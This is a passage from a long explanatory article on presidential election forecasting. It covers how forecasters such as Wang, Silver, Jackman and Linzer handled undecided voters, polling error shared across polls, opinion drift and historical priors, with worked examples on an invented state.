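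| Median and spread of the polls | 3.0 | 0.74 | normal | over 99.9% |
| Median and spread of the polls | 3.0 | 0.74 | t, 3 degrees of freedom | 98.6% |
| Median with a floor of 1.75 | 3.0 | 1.75 | t, 3 degrees of freedom | 91% |

The leads differ by at most 0.2 points, but the chance of an upset ranges from 1 in 9 to almost zero. None of these figures accounts for any error the polls share.

### Undecided voters

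Forecasters usually handle undecided voters in one of two ways. Some, including Linzer and the blogger Darryl Holman, drop them and rescale the rest, which amounts to splitting them in proportion to the candidates' support. Others, including Wang, work with the margin, which amounts to splitting them evenly. For the 49 to 46 poll, a proportional split gives a lead of 3.2 points and an even split gives 3.0, so the choice makes almost no difference.

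The leader's win probability can change a lot if the respondents who chose neither candidate split unevenly. In the invented state, they are about 4.6% of respondents. Suppose each of them votes for one of the two candidates. If they split two to one for the trailing candidate, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.3 and the probability falls from 94.5% to 76%. If they split three to one, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points and the probability falls to 61%.

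Many analysts once believed in the "incumbent rule," which held that most undecided voters end up voting for the challenger because they already know the incumbent and have not been won over. The best-known evidence came from Nick Panagakis, a Chicago pollster who collected 155 final polls, mostly from 1986 and 1988, and found that most undecided voters went to the challenger in 82% of them (Mystery Pollster, 2006). But Panagakis cautioned that the rule applied inconsistently or not at all in presidential races, where voters know both candidates well by November.

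Wang's 1.5-point shift towards Kerry in 2004 came from this rule. The national polls had Bush at 48% and Kerry at 47%. Wang allowed 2% for other candidates, which left 3% undecided, and gave three-quarters of the undecided vote to Kerry. In his list of eight presidential elections between 1956 and 1996, the late shift towards the challenger ranged from 0 to 6 points, with a median of 2.5, so 1.5 was a cautious choice.

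The adjustment raised Kerry's chance of winning the Electoral College from 20% to 73%. In his last update before the vote, Wang added another 1.5 points for turnout, for a total of three, which raised Kerry to 311 electoral votes and a 98% chance of winning. Wang warned that the probabilities held only if his assumptions were right, but they were wrong. Mystery Pollster roughly estimated from the final national polls that only about 40% of undecided voters went to Kerry.

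A week before the 2012 election, Talking Points Memo's *The Incumbent Rule* (2012) called the rule probably the best argument for a Romney victory, while noting that it no longer seemed to hold in presidential races. Romney lost nearly all the close states, so the rule failed again.

A forecaster who assumes an even split can account for the uncertainty in that assumption by adding it to the variance of the lead, without changing the lead itself. In October 2004 Wang estimated that the late shift varied from election to election with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Adding the square of that, 4, to the invented state's variance of 3.07 gives a standard error of 2.7, and the win probability falls from 94.5% to 85%. This is a better use of the historical record than moving the lead, because no one has predicted the direction of these shifts well.

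Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2017), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, also recommend treating the split of undecided voters as uncertain. They analysed 1,905 state polls from the last five weeks of the presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2016, and estimated how much of the polls' error came from assuming that undecided voters split proportionally. The average effect on a candidate's two-party share was 0.3 points in 2004, 0.4 in 2008, 1.0 in 2012 and 2.1 in 2016. Splitting undecided voters evenly did no better overall. In the close states, the only clear effect was in 2016, and it favoured Trump.

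The 2016 figure is probably too high. The same model estimated that 5.5% of voters were still undecided on Election Day that year, so an average effect of 2.1 points would require nearly nine in ten of them to choose the same side. More likely, undecided voters were numerous where the polls were also wrong for other reasons, and the model attributed some of that error to them. The paper notes that its results show an association, not a cause.

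The Huffington Post (2016) allowed for undecided voters in its forecast by adding a third of a state's undecided percentage to the margin of error, so 7.5% undecided added 2.5 points. It still gave Clinton a 98% chance of winning the presidency, and she lost. Allowing for undecided voters is not enough if the polls share some other error.

### Leading in the polls and winning the state

Darryl Holman's simulations, which he published as a hobby on the blog HorsesAss, accounted only for sampling error. On 12 October 2012, *Poll Analysis* (Holman, 2012) gave Obama a 98.4% chance of winning Wisconsin. Five recent polls there had found 4,538 people who chose Obama or Romney, and 52.2% of them chose Obama.

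HorsesAss' *Poll analysis FAQ* describes the procedure. For each poll, the computer draws a possible true share for the Democrat from a beta distribution based on the number of people supporting each candidate. It then simulates as many voters as the poll had decided respondents, each with that probability of voting for the Democrat. It adds up the votes from all the state's polls, and the candidate with more votes wins. Holman repeated this 100,000 times.

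The second draw, of individual voters, doesn't belong in the calculation, because chance variation is large among a few thousand simulated voters but negligible among the millions who vote in a real state. Including it doubles the variance. With sampling error alone, the Wisconsin polls would give Obama 99.8% rather than Holman's 98.4%. In the invented state, the second draw would lower the leader's probability from 94.5% to 87%. The extra variance moved Holman's probabilities toward 50%, but by accident, since it has nothing to do with how polls go wrong.

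In a comment under the October post, Holman argued that Silver's range of possible electoral votes was much too wide, and suggested that this might be because Silver used the normal curve instead of exact binomial draws. That is unlikely, because the two are almost identical for samples of this size. Silver was more likely allowing for errors other than sampling error. Holman also pointed out that his own 2008 average of 364 electoral votes was closer to the actual 365 than Silver's 349. That is evidence about the centre of Holman's forecast, but it doesn't show that his range was the right width.

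The 98.4% is best read as the probability that Obama was ahead among the voters the pollsters were reaching, if those voters had already made up their minds. It doesn't account for polling firms' leans, a lopsided split of undecided voters or a change of opinion in the remaining 25 days. HorsesAss says the simulations don't project to Election Day, except for the one Holman ran that day. The FAQ compares them to the score during a basketball game, which spectators want to know even though it doesn't always predict the winner.

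Such a score can change a lot within weeks. In Colorado on 12 October, seven polls with 4,942 decided voters had Obama at 49.3%, and Holman's simulations gave Romney a 75% chance of winning the state. On Election Day, five polls had Obama at 52.1%, and Holman gave him a 97% chance. Obama won the state. Both figures may have been fair summaries of the polls at the time, but reading the first as a forecast would have made the race look more settled than it was.

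By Election Day there was no time left for opinion to change, but the polls could still be wrong. Holman gave Romney a 63% chance in Florida, based on eight polls with 7,066 decided voters, 49.7% of them for Obama. Obama won the state with 50.4% of the two-party vote, so an error of 0.7 points, small by the standards of state polling, was enough to put the wrong candidate ahead.

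## Errors that all polls share

Averaging more polls does not remove an error that they all share, so the 94.5% for the invented state holds only if its polls have no such error.

### The variance floor

Each poll's lead is a sum of three parts:

poll's lead = true lead + shared error + the poll's own error

The poll's own error comes from the luck of its sample and from its firm's lean relative to other firms. The shared error is the same number in every poll of the state, but it changes from one election to the next, with a variance of b². If the polls' own errors are independent and each has variance v, the variance of an average of N polls is:

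variance of the average = v / N + b²

The first term is s², the square of the standard error calculated so far, and it halves whenever the number of polls doubles. The second term does not depend on N, so no amount of polling brings the variance below b². The win probability becomes:

P(win) = Φ(M / √(s² + b²))

In the invented state, M is 2.8 and s² is 3.07. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 3 points on the lead, the total variance is 3.07 + 9 = 12.07, the standard error rises from 1.75 to 3.47, and the probability falls from 94.5% to 79%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 5.3 and the probability is 70%.

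More polls of the same kind would hardly help. The table assumes that the average lead stays at 2.8 points as polls accumulate.

| Number of polls | No shared error | Shared error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 73% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 79% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% |

A perfect random sample of about 1,060 people has a standard error of 3 points on the lead. If the error shared by all the polls in a state also has a standard deviation of 3 points, those polls together can never be more informative than one such sample. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the limit is a sample of 380.

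The floor also makes many of the earlier choices less important. Without it, the invented state's probability was 89% with a typical design effect and over 99.9% with Wang's median and spread. A shared error of 3 points lowers these figures to 77% and 83%. Accounting for shared error therefore matters more than refining the weights.

### Why the polls cannot reveal it

Polls can share errors because polling firms face the same difficulties. In 2012, fewer than one in ten people whom pollsters tried to interview took part, according to Votamatic's *Can We Trust the Polls?*, which Linzer wrote a week before the vote. If a state is tied but 9% of one candidate's supporters agree to an interview and only 8.5% of the other's do, polls there will show the first candidate ahead by 2.9 points on average. Weighting by age or race will fix this only if the reluctant voters are concentrated in particular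 age groups or races. Firms also have to guess who will turn out, and similar guesses produce similar errors.

Comparing polls with one another does not reveal an error they all share. The four leads in the invented state, 3, 3, 1 and 5 points, fit a true lead of 2.8 points with no shared error just as well as they fit a tied race in which all the polls overstate one candidate's margin by 2.8 points, or a true lead of 5.8 points that they all understate by 3.

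Errors that all polls share limit what forecasters can learn from checks during a campaign. Linzer compared the 2012 state polls with his model's estimates of true opinion and found that 54% of polls fell within the theoretical 50% margin of error, 93% within the 90% margin and 96% within the 95% margin. He concluded that the polls were behaving almost exactly as random samples with small house effects should. This is good evidence against large differences between firms. But the model had estimated true opinion from the same polls, so an error common to all of them would have shifted the estimates too and left the percentages unchanged.

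Sean Trende of RealClearPolitics and Jay Cost of *The Weekly Standard* thought instead that the polls fell into two groups, one of which had samples that were too Democratic, and that averaging mixed the bad polls with the good. Their evidence was that the distribution of poll results had two peaks. Linzer replied that the peaks must be due to chance. Even if half the polls overstated Obama's share by 3 points, the combined distribution would have a single peak, because sampling error would blur the two groups together. In general, two equal normal curves form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which for polls of 800 people means more than 3.5 points on a candidate's share. So the shape of the distribution could neither support nor refute Trende and Cost's theory.

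Linzer pointed out that a general polling failure was just as likely to hide support for Obama as to exaggerate it.

### How large the error has been

Forecasters have to estimate the size of the shared error from past elections, where the result is known. Shirani-Mehr and his co-authors studied 608 races partly to measure it. For each race, their model starts from the actual result and adds an error common to all the race's polls, a straight-line trend over the last three weeks, and some extra variance for each poll beyond what random sampling produces.

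The error that polls share averaged about 2 points of two-party share, in either direction, across presidential, Senate and governors' races. If such errors follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is about 2.5 points, or 5 points on the lead.

Presidential polls were more accurate. They typically missed by 2.5 points of two-party share, compared with the 2.0 points expected from random sampling alone. Because variances add, the extra error was √(2.5² − 2.0²), or 1.5 points, which is 3 points on the lead. Some of it came from differences between firms, so 3 points is closer to an upper limit for the shared error in those presidential races.

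Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, argue that this method exaggerates the errors. If a candidate gains 2 points in the last ten days, a flawless poll taken before the gain will look 2 points wrong when compared with the result. A straight-line trend corrects for steady movement but not for a sudden shift or a reversal, so the estimates depend too heavily on how many days of polling are included. In some states in 2008, changing the number of days reversed which candidate the straight-line model found the polls had favoured.

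Their own model starts from the election result and works backwards, allowing opinion to drift a little each day. Early polls count for less in races where opinion was volatile. The model's error estimates are nearly the same whether it uses 10 days of polls or 100. Its estimates of the shared errors are about 10% smaller than the straight-line model's in presidential races and 25% smaller in Senate races. It also indicates that the straight-line model's extra variance is two to three times too large.

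The correction is worth making, but it leaves most of the shared error uncorrected. It also matters less for a forecast than for an estimate of current opinion, because a forecaster in late October has to allow for late shifts in opinion as well as mistakes in the polls. Both make every poll of a race miss in the same direction.

Tierney and Volfovsky found no consistent lean towards either party in polls from the 2004 to 2020 elections. In 2016 and 2020, however, state polls overstated the Democrats' share of the two-party vote by about 2 points, and so their margin by about 4. In 2024 the final polling averages again understated Trump in all seven swing states, by roughly 2 points on the margin. Subtracting a few points from every Democrat to correct for these errors would have made the 2012 forecast worse, because that year's polls understated Obama.

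### Jackman's conversion

Jackman's polling average required the house effects of all the firms in his database to average zero. This rule works well for following the polls from day to day, but it implies that the shared error is zero, so he relaxed it for the forecast of 30 October 2012, a week before the election.

He began with a table Silver had compiled of polling averages and results in the ten presidential elections from 1972 to 2008. The evidence was thin. The 1972 "average" was a single poll, while the very accurate 2008 average contained 24. The polls had missed badly in 1980 and 1996.

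Jackman gave each election a weight:

weight = 0.8^k × number of polls in the average

Here k is the number of elections back from 2008. The 2008 election has a weight of 24, and 1972 has a weight of 0.8⁹ × 1, or 0.13. Discounting old elections makes sense because telephone habits and polling methods have changed. Jackman chose 0.8 by trial and error, said the results were not very sensitive to it, and called the weighting scheme as a whole rather arbitrary.

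Weighting elections by their number of polls is harder to defend. A single poll can miss because of sampling error alone, so 1972 deserves little weight. But once an average contains a dozen polls, nearly all of its miss is shared error, and we learn no more about that error from 24 polls than from 12. The weighting therefore gave too much influence to 2008, when the polls happened to do very well.

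He then fitted a t-distribution to the weighted misses because he did not want ten elections to rule out a much larger failure. His estimates were:

| Feature of the distribution | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (points towards the Democrat) | 0.36 | −0.94 to 1.7 |
| Scale (points) | 0.57 | 0.11 to 2.3 |
| Degrees of freedom | 11.3 | 1.2 to 28.8 |

With exactly these point estimates, a t-distribution would put 95% of misses within about 1.3 points of its centre. But ten elections are too few to estimate these values precisely, as the ranges show, so Jackman drew many simulated misses from the fitted model, allowing for the uncertainty in all three estimates. Half of these misses fell between −0.9 and 1.6 points, and 95% fell between −4.4 and 5.3. He then moved the centre of the distribution to zero, because the estimated Democratic lean of 0.36 points was too small and too uncertain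 to take seriously.

Finally, he ran the polling model again, requiring the house effects to average a number drawn from the distribution of misses rather than zero. Some simulations therefore treated the whole polling industry as too favourable to Obama, and others as too favourable to Romney. The table shows Obama's chances in the closest states and the final figures from a week later.

| State | Ahead in the polls, 29 October | Winning, 29 October | Winning, final |
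|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 97% | 71% | 93% |
| New Hampshire | 82% | 63% | 83% |
| Virginia | 75% | 59% | 78% |
| Colorado | 75% | 59% | 77% |
| Florida | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| North Carolina | 11% | 32% | 28% |

When Jackman allowed for shared error, every state's win probability moved towards 50%, and those furthest from 50% moved most. Obama's chance of winning Ohio fell from 97% to 71%. On a normal curve, those probabilities correspond to leads of 1.9 and 0.55 standard errors. If his lead stayed the same, its standard error more than tripled, and shared error made up about nine-tenths of the new variance. His chance of winning the Electoral College fell from above 95% to the low 70s.

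Jackman suspected that he had allowed for too much polling error. The political scientist John Sides had summarized the historical research as showing that polls in very close elections miss by 1 or 2 points at most, while the fitted distribution allowed for misses of 5. Jackman wrote in the same HuffPost post that if he adjusted the probabilities, he would move them back towards the polling averages.

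### What changed in the last week

Obama's chance in Ohio could have risen from 71% to 93% because his lead grew or because Jackman reduced the allowance for shared error. The HuffPost post with the final forecasts mentions a run of polls favorable to Obama in the last few days and describes no change to the allowance. The morning after the vote, Jackman wrote in *Pollster Predictive Performance, 51 out of 51* (2012) that the final probabilities still allowed for error in the polling averages.

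*2012 gwern notes*, a pseudonymous writer's collection of that year's predictions, lists Jackman's final two-party share and win probability for most states. In Ohio, Obama had 51.9% of the two-party vote, a lead of 3.8 points, and a 93% chance of winning, which implies a standard error of 2.6 points on the lead. The same calculation gives between 2.5 and 2.8 for New Hampshire, Virginia, Colorado and North Carolina. The October allowance seems to have still been in place, since its range of −4.4 to 5.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.5.

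If Ohio's standard error was also 2.6 points on 29 October, the 71% corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Obama's lead would then have grown in a week by 2.4 points in Ohio and by about 1.5 points in New Hampshire, Virginia and Colorado. Jackman's national average moved by a similar amount, from a Romney lead of 0.2–0.6 points to an Obama lead of 1.6 points. New polls probably explain most of the rise.

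North Carolina does not fit as well. Obama's chance there fell from 32% to 28% while the polls were moving his way elsewhere. A few good polls for Romney in the state could explain the drop, but so could a smaller allowance for shared polling error, which would lower a trailing candidate's probability. Jackman may have reduced the allowance somewhat, since he had said he leaned toward doing so.

### Silver's argument about biased state polls

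On 2 November, Silver argued that Romney could win only if the state polls were biased. Obama led in enough states, and in enough polls of each, that sampling error could no longer plausibly explain his lead. The remaining risk was that the polls were wrong in the same direction. Silver's model then gave Romney about a 16% chance of winning.

Silver said that his caution about systematic error accounted for much of the 16%. Wang (2012), in *Comparisons among aggregators and modelers*, estimated that this caution was equivalent to assuming a shared error with a 95% range of about 5 points in either direction.

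Wang's Meta-Margin, the uniform shift in all state polls that would produce a tie in the Electoral College, stood at 2.6 points in Obama's favour. If the 95% range for shared error is 5 points either way, the standard deviation is 2.55 points, so Obama was almost exactly one standard deviation from losing and Romney had a 15% chance of winning. Silver and Jackman seem to have made nearly the same allowance for shared error, which is not surprising because Jackman had used Silver's table of past misses.

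Silver also checked how often the leader in state polls had lost. A reader of Wang's post quoted Silver's count, which covered 77 state contests since 1988 with at least three polls in the final week. The candidate ahead in the polling average won 74 of them, an upset rate of 4%. Many of those states cannot have been close, so the rate for leads of 2 or 3 points must be higher, though the count doesn't show by how much.

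### Should the error be set to zero?

Wang thought Silver was allowing for too much uncertainty. He set the shared error to zero when tracking the race, for three reasons.

Wang had mistakenly adjusted for Kerry in 2004. He set the adjustment at zero but let readers who disagreed enter their own figure. A reader who expected a turnout drive to add 2 points to a candidate's support would enter 2, and one who expected 2% of voters to switch sides would enter 4.

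He also thought that state polls had a good record, and estimated that their shared error had been only 1 to 2 points in 2004 and 2008. National polls were worse. Wang (2012) calculated in *National polls and state polls* that their medians had missed the results of the three elections from 2000 to 2008 by 0.3, 1.4 and 2.5 points, when perfect methods would have missed by 0.6 on average.

Most states are not close enough for a small error shared by all polls to change the leader. Obama's median lead in Ohio was 3.0 points with a standard error of 0.5, so an error of 1 or 2 points would not have reversed it. Wang counted only two states, Virginia and Florida, where an error that size could have changed the leader.

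Linzer made a similar assumption about the polls' accuracy. His state forecasts for 2008 had been accurate to within 1.4 points on average and to within 0.4 points in the most competitive states, and studies of the polls in 2000, 2004 and 2008 had found them very accurate. He stated the assumption explicitly in Votamatic's *Another Look at Survey Bias* (2012), writing that Obama was almost certain to win if the state polls were right.

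The main reply to Wang is that a shared polling error can average zero over many elections and still be 3 points in any one of them. Centring the error on zero is reasonable, and Jackman did so too, but a forecaster who fixes it at zero also removes its variance.

If the error in state polls averages 1.5 points in size, the middle of Wang's own range, its standard deviation on a normal curve is about 1.9 points. With a Meta-Margin of 2.6, Romney's chance of winning would then be 8%, half of Silver's figure. But Wang's final prediction gave Obama 99.2%, leaving Romney less than 1%. That prediction allowed all the states to shift together, but the shift represented changes in opinion, so it shrank as Election Day approached, while errors in the polls themselves do not.

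In the final figures that Gwern collected for Wang, a 2-point lead in a state gives an 84% chance of winning it, a 3-point lead 93% and a 5-point lead 99%. These are exactly the probabilities from a normal curve with a standard error of 2 points, which is far more cautious than the 0.5 points Wang had calculated from the spread of the Ohio polls. The final figures for Ohio are below, with Linzer's and Jackman's leads on a two-party basis.

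| Forecaster | Obama's lead | Win probability | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzer | 3.2 points | 99.9% | 1.1 points |
| Wang | 3.0 points | 93% | 2.0 points |
| Jackman | 3.8 points | 93% | 2.6 points |

Silver gave Obama a 91% chance of winning Ohio. So on individual states, Wang was close to Silver and Jackman, and only Linzer allowed almost nothing for shared error. Wang and Silver disagreed mostly about Obama's chance of winning the presidency, which depends partly on whether the errors in different states go in the same direction.

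Polls in 2016 and 2020 overstated the Democratic margin by about 4 points, at least twice the error Wang had allowed for. An error of that size in Obama's favour in 2012 would have erased his polling lead in Ohio and the whole Meta-Margin. Silver's range of 5 points either way would have included an error that large.

### Shifting the assumed error in a 2016 model

Later forecasting models include a shared error explicitly, but modellers still have to choose its centre and size. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, tested how much this choice matters in a model used by *The Economist*. The model includes a polling error for each state. Before any polls are added, it assumes that these errors are zero on average and that similar states tend to have similar errors.

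The researchers ran the model on the data available 14 days before the 2016 election. The polls had Clinton well ahead in many states, but a prediction based on the economy, presidential approval and past votes implied a close race. They then moved the centre of the assumed polling error away from zero in small steps and recorded how the other parts of the model changed.

Most of each shift went into the polling-error term, and the estimates of actual support changed with it. The terms for individual firms, interview methods and types of respondent hardly moved. This is expected if polls contain no information about an error they all share. The polls could not correct a wrong assumption, so it carried through to the forecast.

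The test exposed another weakness. The model can account for a gap between the polls and the economic prediction by moving all the states together, and the forecasters use their judgement to set how easily it does so. When Han and his co-authors made such movement harder, the model attributed part of the gap to interview method and type of respondent, so a general disagreement between polls and economic data appeared as a difference between, for example, telephone and online surveys. They also found that the model treated errors favouring one party differently from errors favouring the other, and they traced this to choices in preparing the data that had seemed harmless.

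Han and colleagues recommend allowing the assumed polling error to differ from zero and loosening the fixed links between states. They also want forecasters to carry information from one election to the next instead of assuming each time that the polls are right on average. This would have helped in 2020, when the polls erred in the same direction as in 2016. It would have hurt in a year like 2012 if polls in the previous election had overstated support for the Democrats, so a model that uses past errors still needs to allow for a wide range of errors in the next election.

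## Time left before the vote and information beyond the polls

The 79% win probability for the invented state allows for a shared polling error of 3 points, but not for voters changing their minds between the polls and the vote. A forecaster has to allow for such changes if Election Day is weeks away. Some forecasters also use information from outside the polls, such as economic growth, to judge which way opinion is likely to move.

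### Random drift

In 2012 Wang assumed that opinion was equally likely to move towards either candidate, and by the same amount in every state. The likely size of the movement depended only on D, the number of days left:

standard deviation of drift = 2.2 × √(D / 20) points on the lead

The square root comes from a random walk, a series of independent steps in random directions. The variances of independent steps add, so quadrupling the number of days quadruples the variance and doubles the standard deviation. Wang's formula is equivalent to a random step of about half a point every day.

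With d for the standard deviation of drift, the win probability becomes:

P(win) = Φ(M / √(s² + b² + d²))

In the invented state 20 days before the vote, d is 2.2. The total variance is 3.07 + 9 + 2.2², or 16.91, so the standard error is 4.1 points. The leader's probability falls from 79% to 75%.

| Days left | Standard deviation of drift | Win probability, no shared error | Win probability, shared error of 3 points |
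|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94.5% | 79% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 91% | 78% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 88% | 77% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 84% | 75% |

Drift matters much less to a forecaster who has already allowed for shared error, because the standard error was large to begin with.

The 2.2 came from past swings in the Meta-Margin, Wang's measure of the national race. He used 2.2 unchanged for summer predictions and the formula as the election drew near. He chose the 20 after measuring how much the Meta-Margin had changed over intervals of different lengths in 2008. The average change grew roughly with the square root of the interval and reached half its maximum after about 20 days.

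It isn't clear which campaign the 2.2 describes. The text of Wang's paper gives it as the standard deviation of the Meta-Margin in 2004, when a president was running for re-election as in 2012, but the paper's table lists 1.2 for 2004 and 2.2 for 2008. The figure for 2012 was 1.2. Using 1.2 for the last 20 days would give the invented state 78%. Gallup's national polls in six re-election races from 1972 to 2004 had standard deviations between 2.9 and 4.9 points, partly because of sampling error. Using 4.9 would give 68%.

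The answer therefore depends on which past campaigns a forecaster thinks the current one resembles. In *Sharpening the 2016 Presidential Forecast* (Princeton Election Consortium, 2016), Wang contrasted the volatile campaigns of 1952 to 1992 with the steadier ones from 1996 to 2012, and put 2016 in the steadier group.

Wang also gave drift the fat tails of a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. He was thinking of the 1980 race between Ronald Reagan and Jimmy Carter, when the national polling lead had a standard deviation of about 6 points. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *A final unskewing* (2012), this change lowered the August estimate of Obama's chance of re-election from 91% to 87%. A Meta-Margin of 3.0 points with a drift of 2.2 gives both figures.

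By the eve of the election, Obama's win probability depended entirely on the tails of the assumed distribution. With one day left, the formula gives a drift of 0.49 points, so Obama's Meta-Margin of 2.6 was more than five standard deviations from a tie. A normal curve would have put Romney's chance below 1 in 10 million. The t-distribution gives Obama a 99.3% chance, close to the 99.2% that Wang published.

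Opinion in 2012 seemed to have a tendency to return to where it started, which a random walk does not have. The Meta-Margin averaged 3.0 points over the campaign. It moved towards Romney after he chose Paul Ryan as his running mate and again after the first debate, and each time it moved back. Wang later conceded, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?*, that polling changes do not really behave like a random walk. If opinion tends to return to some level, a forecaster who can estimate that level can do better than one who assumes that today's lead is the best guess for November.

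### Linzer's model of opinion

The model in Linzer's *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (2013) estimates each state's vote from historical data and updates that estimate with polls. It also estimates support for the candidates in every state on every day of the campaign, including days without polls.

It starts with the polls. If π is the Democrat's share of a state's decided voters on a given day, the number of Democratic supporters in a poll of n decided voters follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution that gives the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

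supporters ~ Binomial(n, π)

Next, the model splits π into a term for the state, β, and a term for the whole country, δ:

π = inverse logit(β + δ)

The logit of a share π is the natural logarithm of π / (1 − π). It is 0 for a share of 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones, and it has no upper or lower limit. The inverse logit turns the sum back into a share between 0 and 1. If δ falls by 0.04, the Democrat loses about 1 point of two-party share in every state close to even.

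Both terms follow random walks, but Linzer ran the walks backwards from Election Day:

β today ~ Normal(β tomorrow, σβ²)

δ today ~ Normal(δ tomorrow, σδ²)

The model estimates the daily variances, σβ² and σδ², from the polls. Linzer fixed δ at zero on Election Day, so its value on earlier days measures how far the Democrat is running ahead of or behind the expected result nationally. He ran the random walks backwards from Election Day because history gives some idea of how people will vote but not of how their preferences will change before then.

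Finally, each state needs a prior for its value of β on Election Day:

β on Election Day ~ Normal(logit(h), 1/τ)

Here h is a forecast for the state made without polls of the race. The precision τ is 1 divided by the variance, so a larger τ means more trust in h.

As in other Bayesian forecasts, the probability of winning a state is the fraction of simulated draws in which π on Election Day is above one half. In his test on the 2008 election, Linzer ran three sequences of 200,000 steps, threw away the first half of each and kept every 300th step of the rest. That left about 1,000 draws, so the probabilities came in increments of about a tenth of a percentage point.

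### The forecast from history

Linzer took h from the Time-for-Change model of the political scientist Alan Abramowitz, which predicts the national vote from three facts about an election year. They are economic growth in the second quarter, the president's approval rating in June minus the disapproval rating, and whether the president's party has already held office for two or more terms. Votamatic fitted the model to the 16 elections from 1948 to 2008:

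incumbent party's share = 51.5 + 0.6 × growth + 0.1 × net approval − 4.3 if two or more terms

In 2012, growth was 1.3%, net approval was −0.8 and Obama's party had held the White House for one term. The formula gives Obama 51.5 + 0.78 − 0.08, or 52.2% of the two-party vote. He received 52.0%.

Linzer assumed uniform swing, meaning that every state moves by the same amount from one election to the next, which has been roughly true since 1980. He therefore calculated Obama's expected share in each state by subtracting the predicted national drop from Obama's 2008 share there. Obama won 53.7% nationally in 2008 and was predicted to win 52.2% in 2012, a drop of 1.5 points, but Votamatic gives the drop as 1.3. That figure is probably left over from an earlier growth estimate of 1.7%, which would have put Obama at 52.4%. Linzer also subtracted 6 points from Obama's share in Massachusetts, where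 Romney had been governor, and added 6 in Arizona, the home state of Obama's 2008 opponent, John McCain.

Abramowitz revised his model for 2012. According to the Center for Politics (2012), the new version gave a first-term president a bonus of only 2.5 points, and Abramowitz expected Obama to have a much harder race. Another economic model put Obama at about 47.5% of the vote.

### How much the prior counts

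Linzer set τ at 10 for forecasts made early in the campaign and 20 once the second-quarter growth figure was available. In a close race, a poll of n people measures the logit of a candidate's share with a precision of about n / 4, so a prior with τ = 10 carries as much information as a poll of 40 people, and one with τ = 20 as much as a poll of 80.

Rigdon, Jacobson and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Prediction Model for the U.S. Presidential Election*, had reached a similar figure by a different method. They based their prior on each state's past votes and looked for a weight that gave sensible win probabilities in the 2004 candidates' home states. A weight of 4 imaginary voters gave Kerry a 37% chance of winning Texas, which was too high. A weight of 400 gave Bush a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of winning Massachusetts, which was too low. They settled on 40, which gave Kerry 18% in Texas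 and Bush 1% in Massachusetts.

A prior worth 80 imaginary respondents has little effect in a state with several recent polls, such as the invented state, where four polls contain 3,100 interviews. But Linzer's model has a separate prior for each of the 50 states and treats their errors as independent. Together the priors are equivalent to 4,000 respondents interviewed on Election Day, which gives the average result across the states a standard error of about 0.8 points. The model therefore constrains the national level of the forecast quite tightly but allows each state to differ from it.

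Linzer found that 98% of daily changes in a state's opinion in 2008 were smaller than half a point, which suggests a typical daily change of about 0.2 points of two-party share. If national opinion changes by about that much each day and the polls are precise, a rough calculation gives the historical forecast about 80% of the weight in setting the national level 60 days before the vote, half at 15 days and about a sixth at three days.

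In 2012, Votamatic's *Aftermath of the First Debate* estimated that 1.5 points of two-party share had moved to Romney in about a week. This put Obama, who had been ahead of the historical forecast, slightly behind it. Linzer's forecast stayed at 332 electoral votes for Obama because his model pulled towards the historical forecast and so treated much of the movement as temporary.

Silver's electoral vote forecast moved much more than Linzer's. According to Votamatic, it peaked at 320 for Obama before the debate, fell to 283 and finished at 313. Linzer thought steadiness was perhaps his own forecast's greatest achievement. But a firm prior makes a forecast steady whether or not the prior is right, and in 2012 the prior, from the Time-for-Change model, happened to come within 0.2 points of the result.

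During the summer, Linzer tested how much the forecast depended on the national prior by rerunning the model with different values. Votamatic reported that Obama's chance of winning the election was 97% with a prior of 52.7%, the figure the site was then using. It was 89% with a prior of 51.7% and 81% with 50.7%. Obama's strong state polls kept his chance high even with the lowest of these priors. A prior of 47.5% would have lowered his chance much further.

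The prior may have been too firm. An error in the national forecast affects all 50 states at once, so the errors of the state priors are not independent. The early Time-for-Change forecast for 2008 gave Obama 56.8%, and he won 53.7%. With τ = 10, the model gives the average across the states a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 3.1-point miss was nearly three standard errors. A more cautious version would add the same uncertain number to every state's prior.

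### States with few polls

Pollsters concentrate on states where the race is close. In 2008 they polled Florida and Ohio 113 times each, but Hawaii, Vermont, Idaho and Nebraska fewer than ten times each. Between May and August they polled Indiana only six times, although Obama went on to win it by about one point.

Linzer's model fills gaps in a state's polling with polls from other states, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Because δ is the same in every state, a drop in Obama's support in well-polled states lowers the estimate for Indiana even in a week without an Indiana poll. The 2008 estimate for Indiana therefore dips after McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate, although there were hardly any polls there at the time.

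Using polls from other states to estimate opinion in one state works only while states move together. For most of the 2008 campaign they did, and the national term accounted for most of the change in state opinion. In the last four weeks, however, the states began to move towards their final results in different directions. Polls elsewhere cannot show a change that happens in only one state, and Linzer's largest errors came in safe states with few polls.

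### Why Linzer left extra polling error alone

Linzer knew that polls vary more than random sampling alone would produce. One of his two reasons for not correcting for this was that he had too little data to estimate how most firms' polls leaned. More than 150 organisations published state polls in 2008, and half of them published only one or two.

The other problem is that a simple correction for extra polling error would reduce the model's estimate of drift, the change in opinion over time. The correction treats each poll as if it had a smaller sample, say 400 people instead of 800. The model would then attribute more of the ups and downs in the polls to noise and less to real change in opinion. It would estimate smaller daily steps and project less movement before November, making the forecast even more overconfident.

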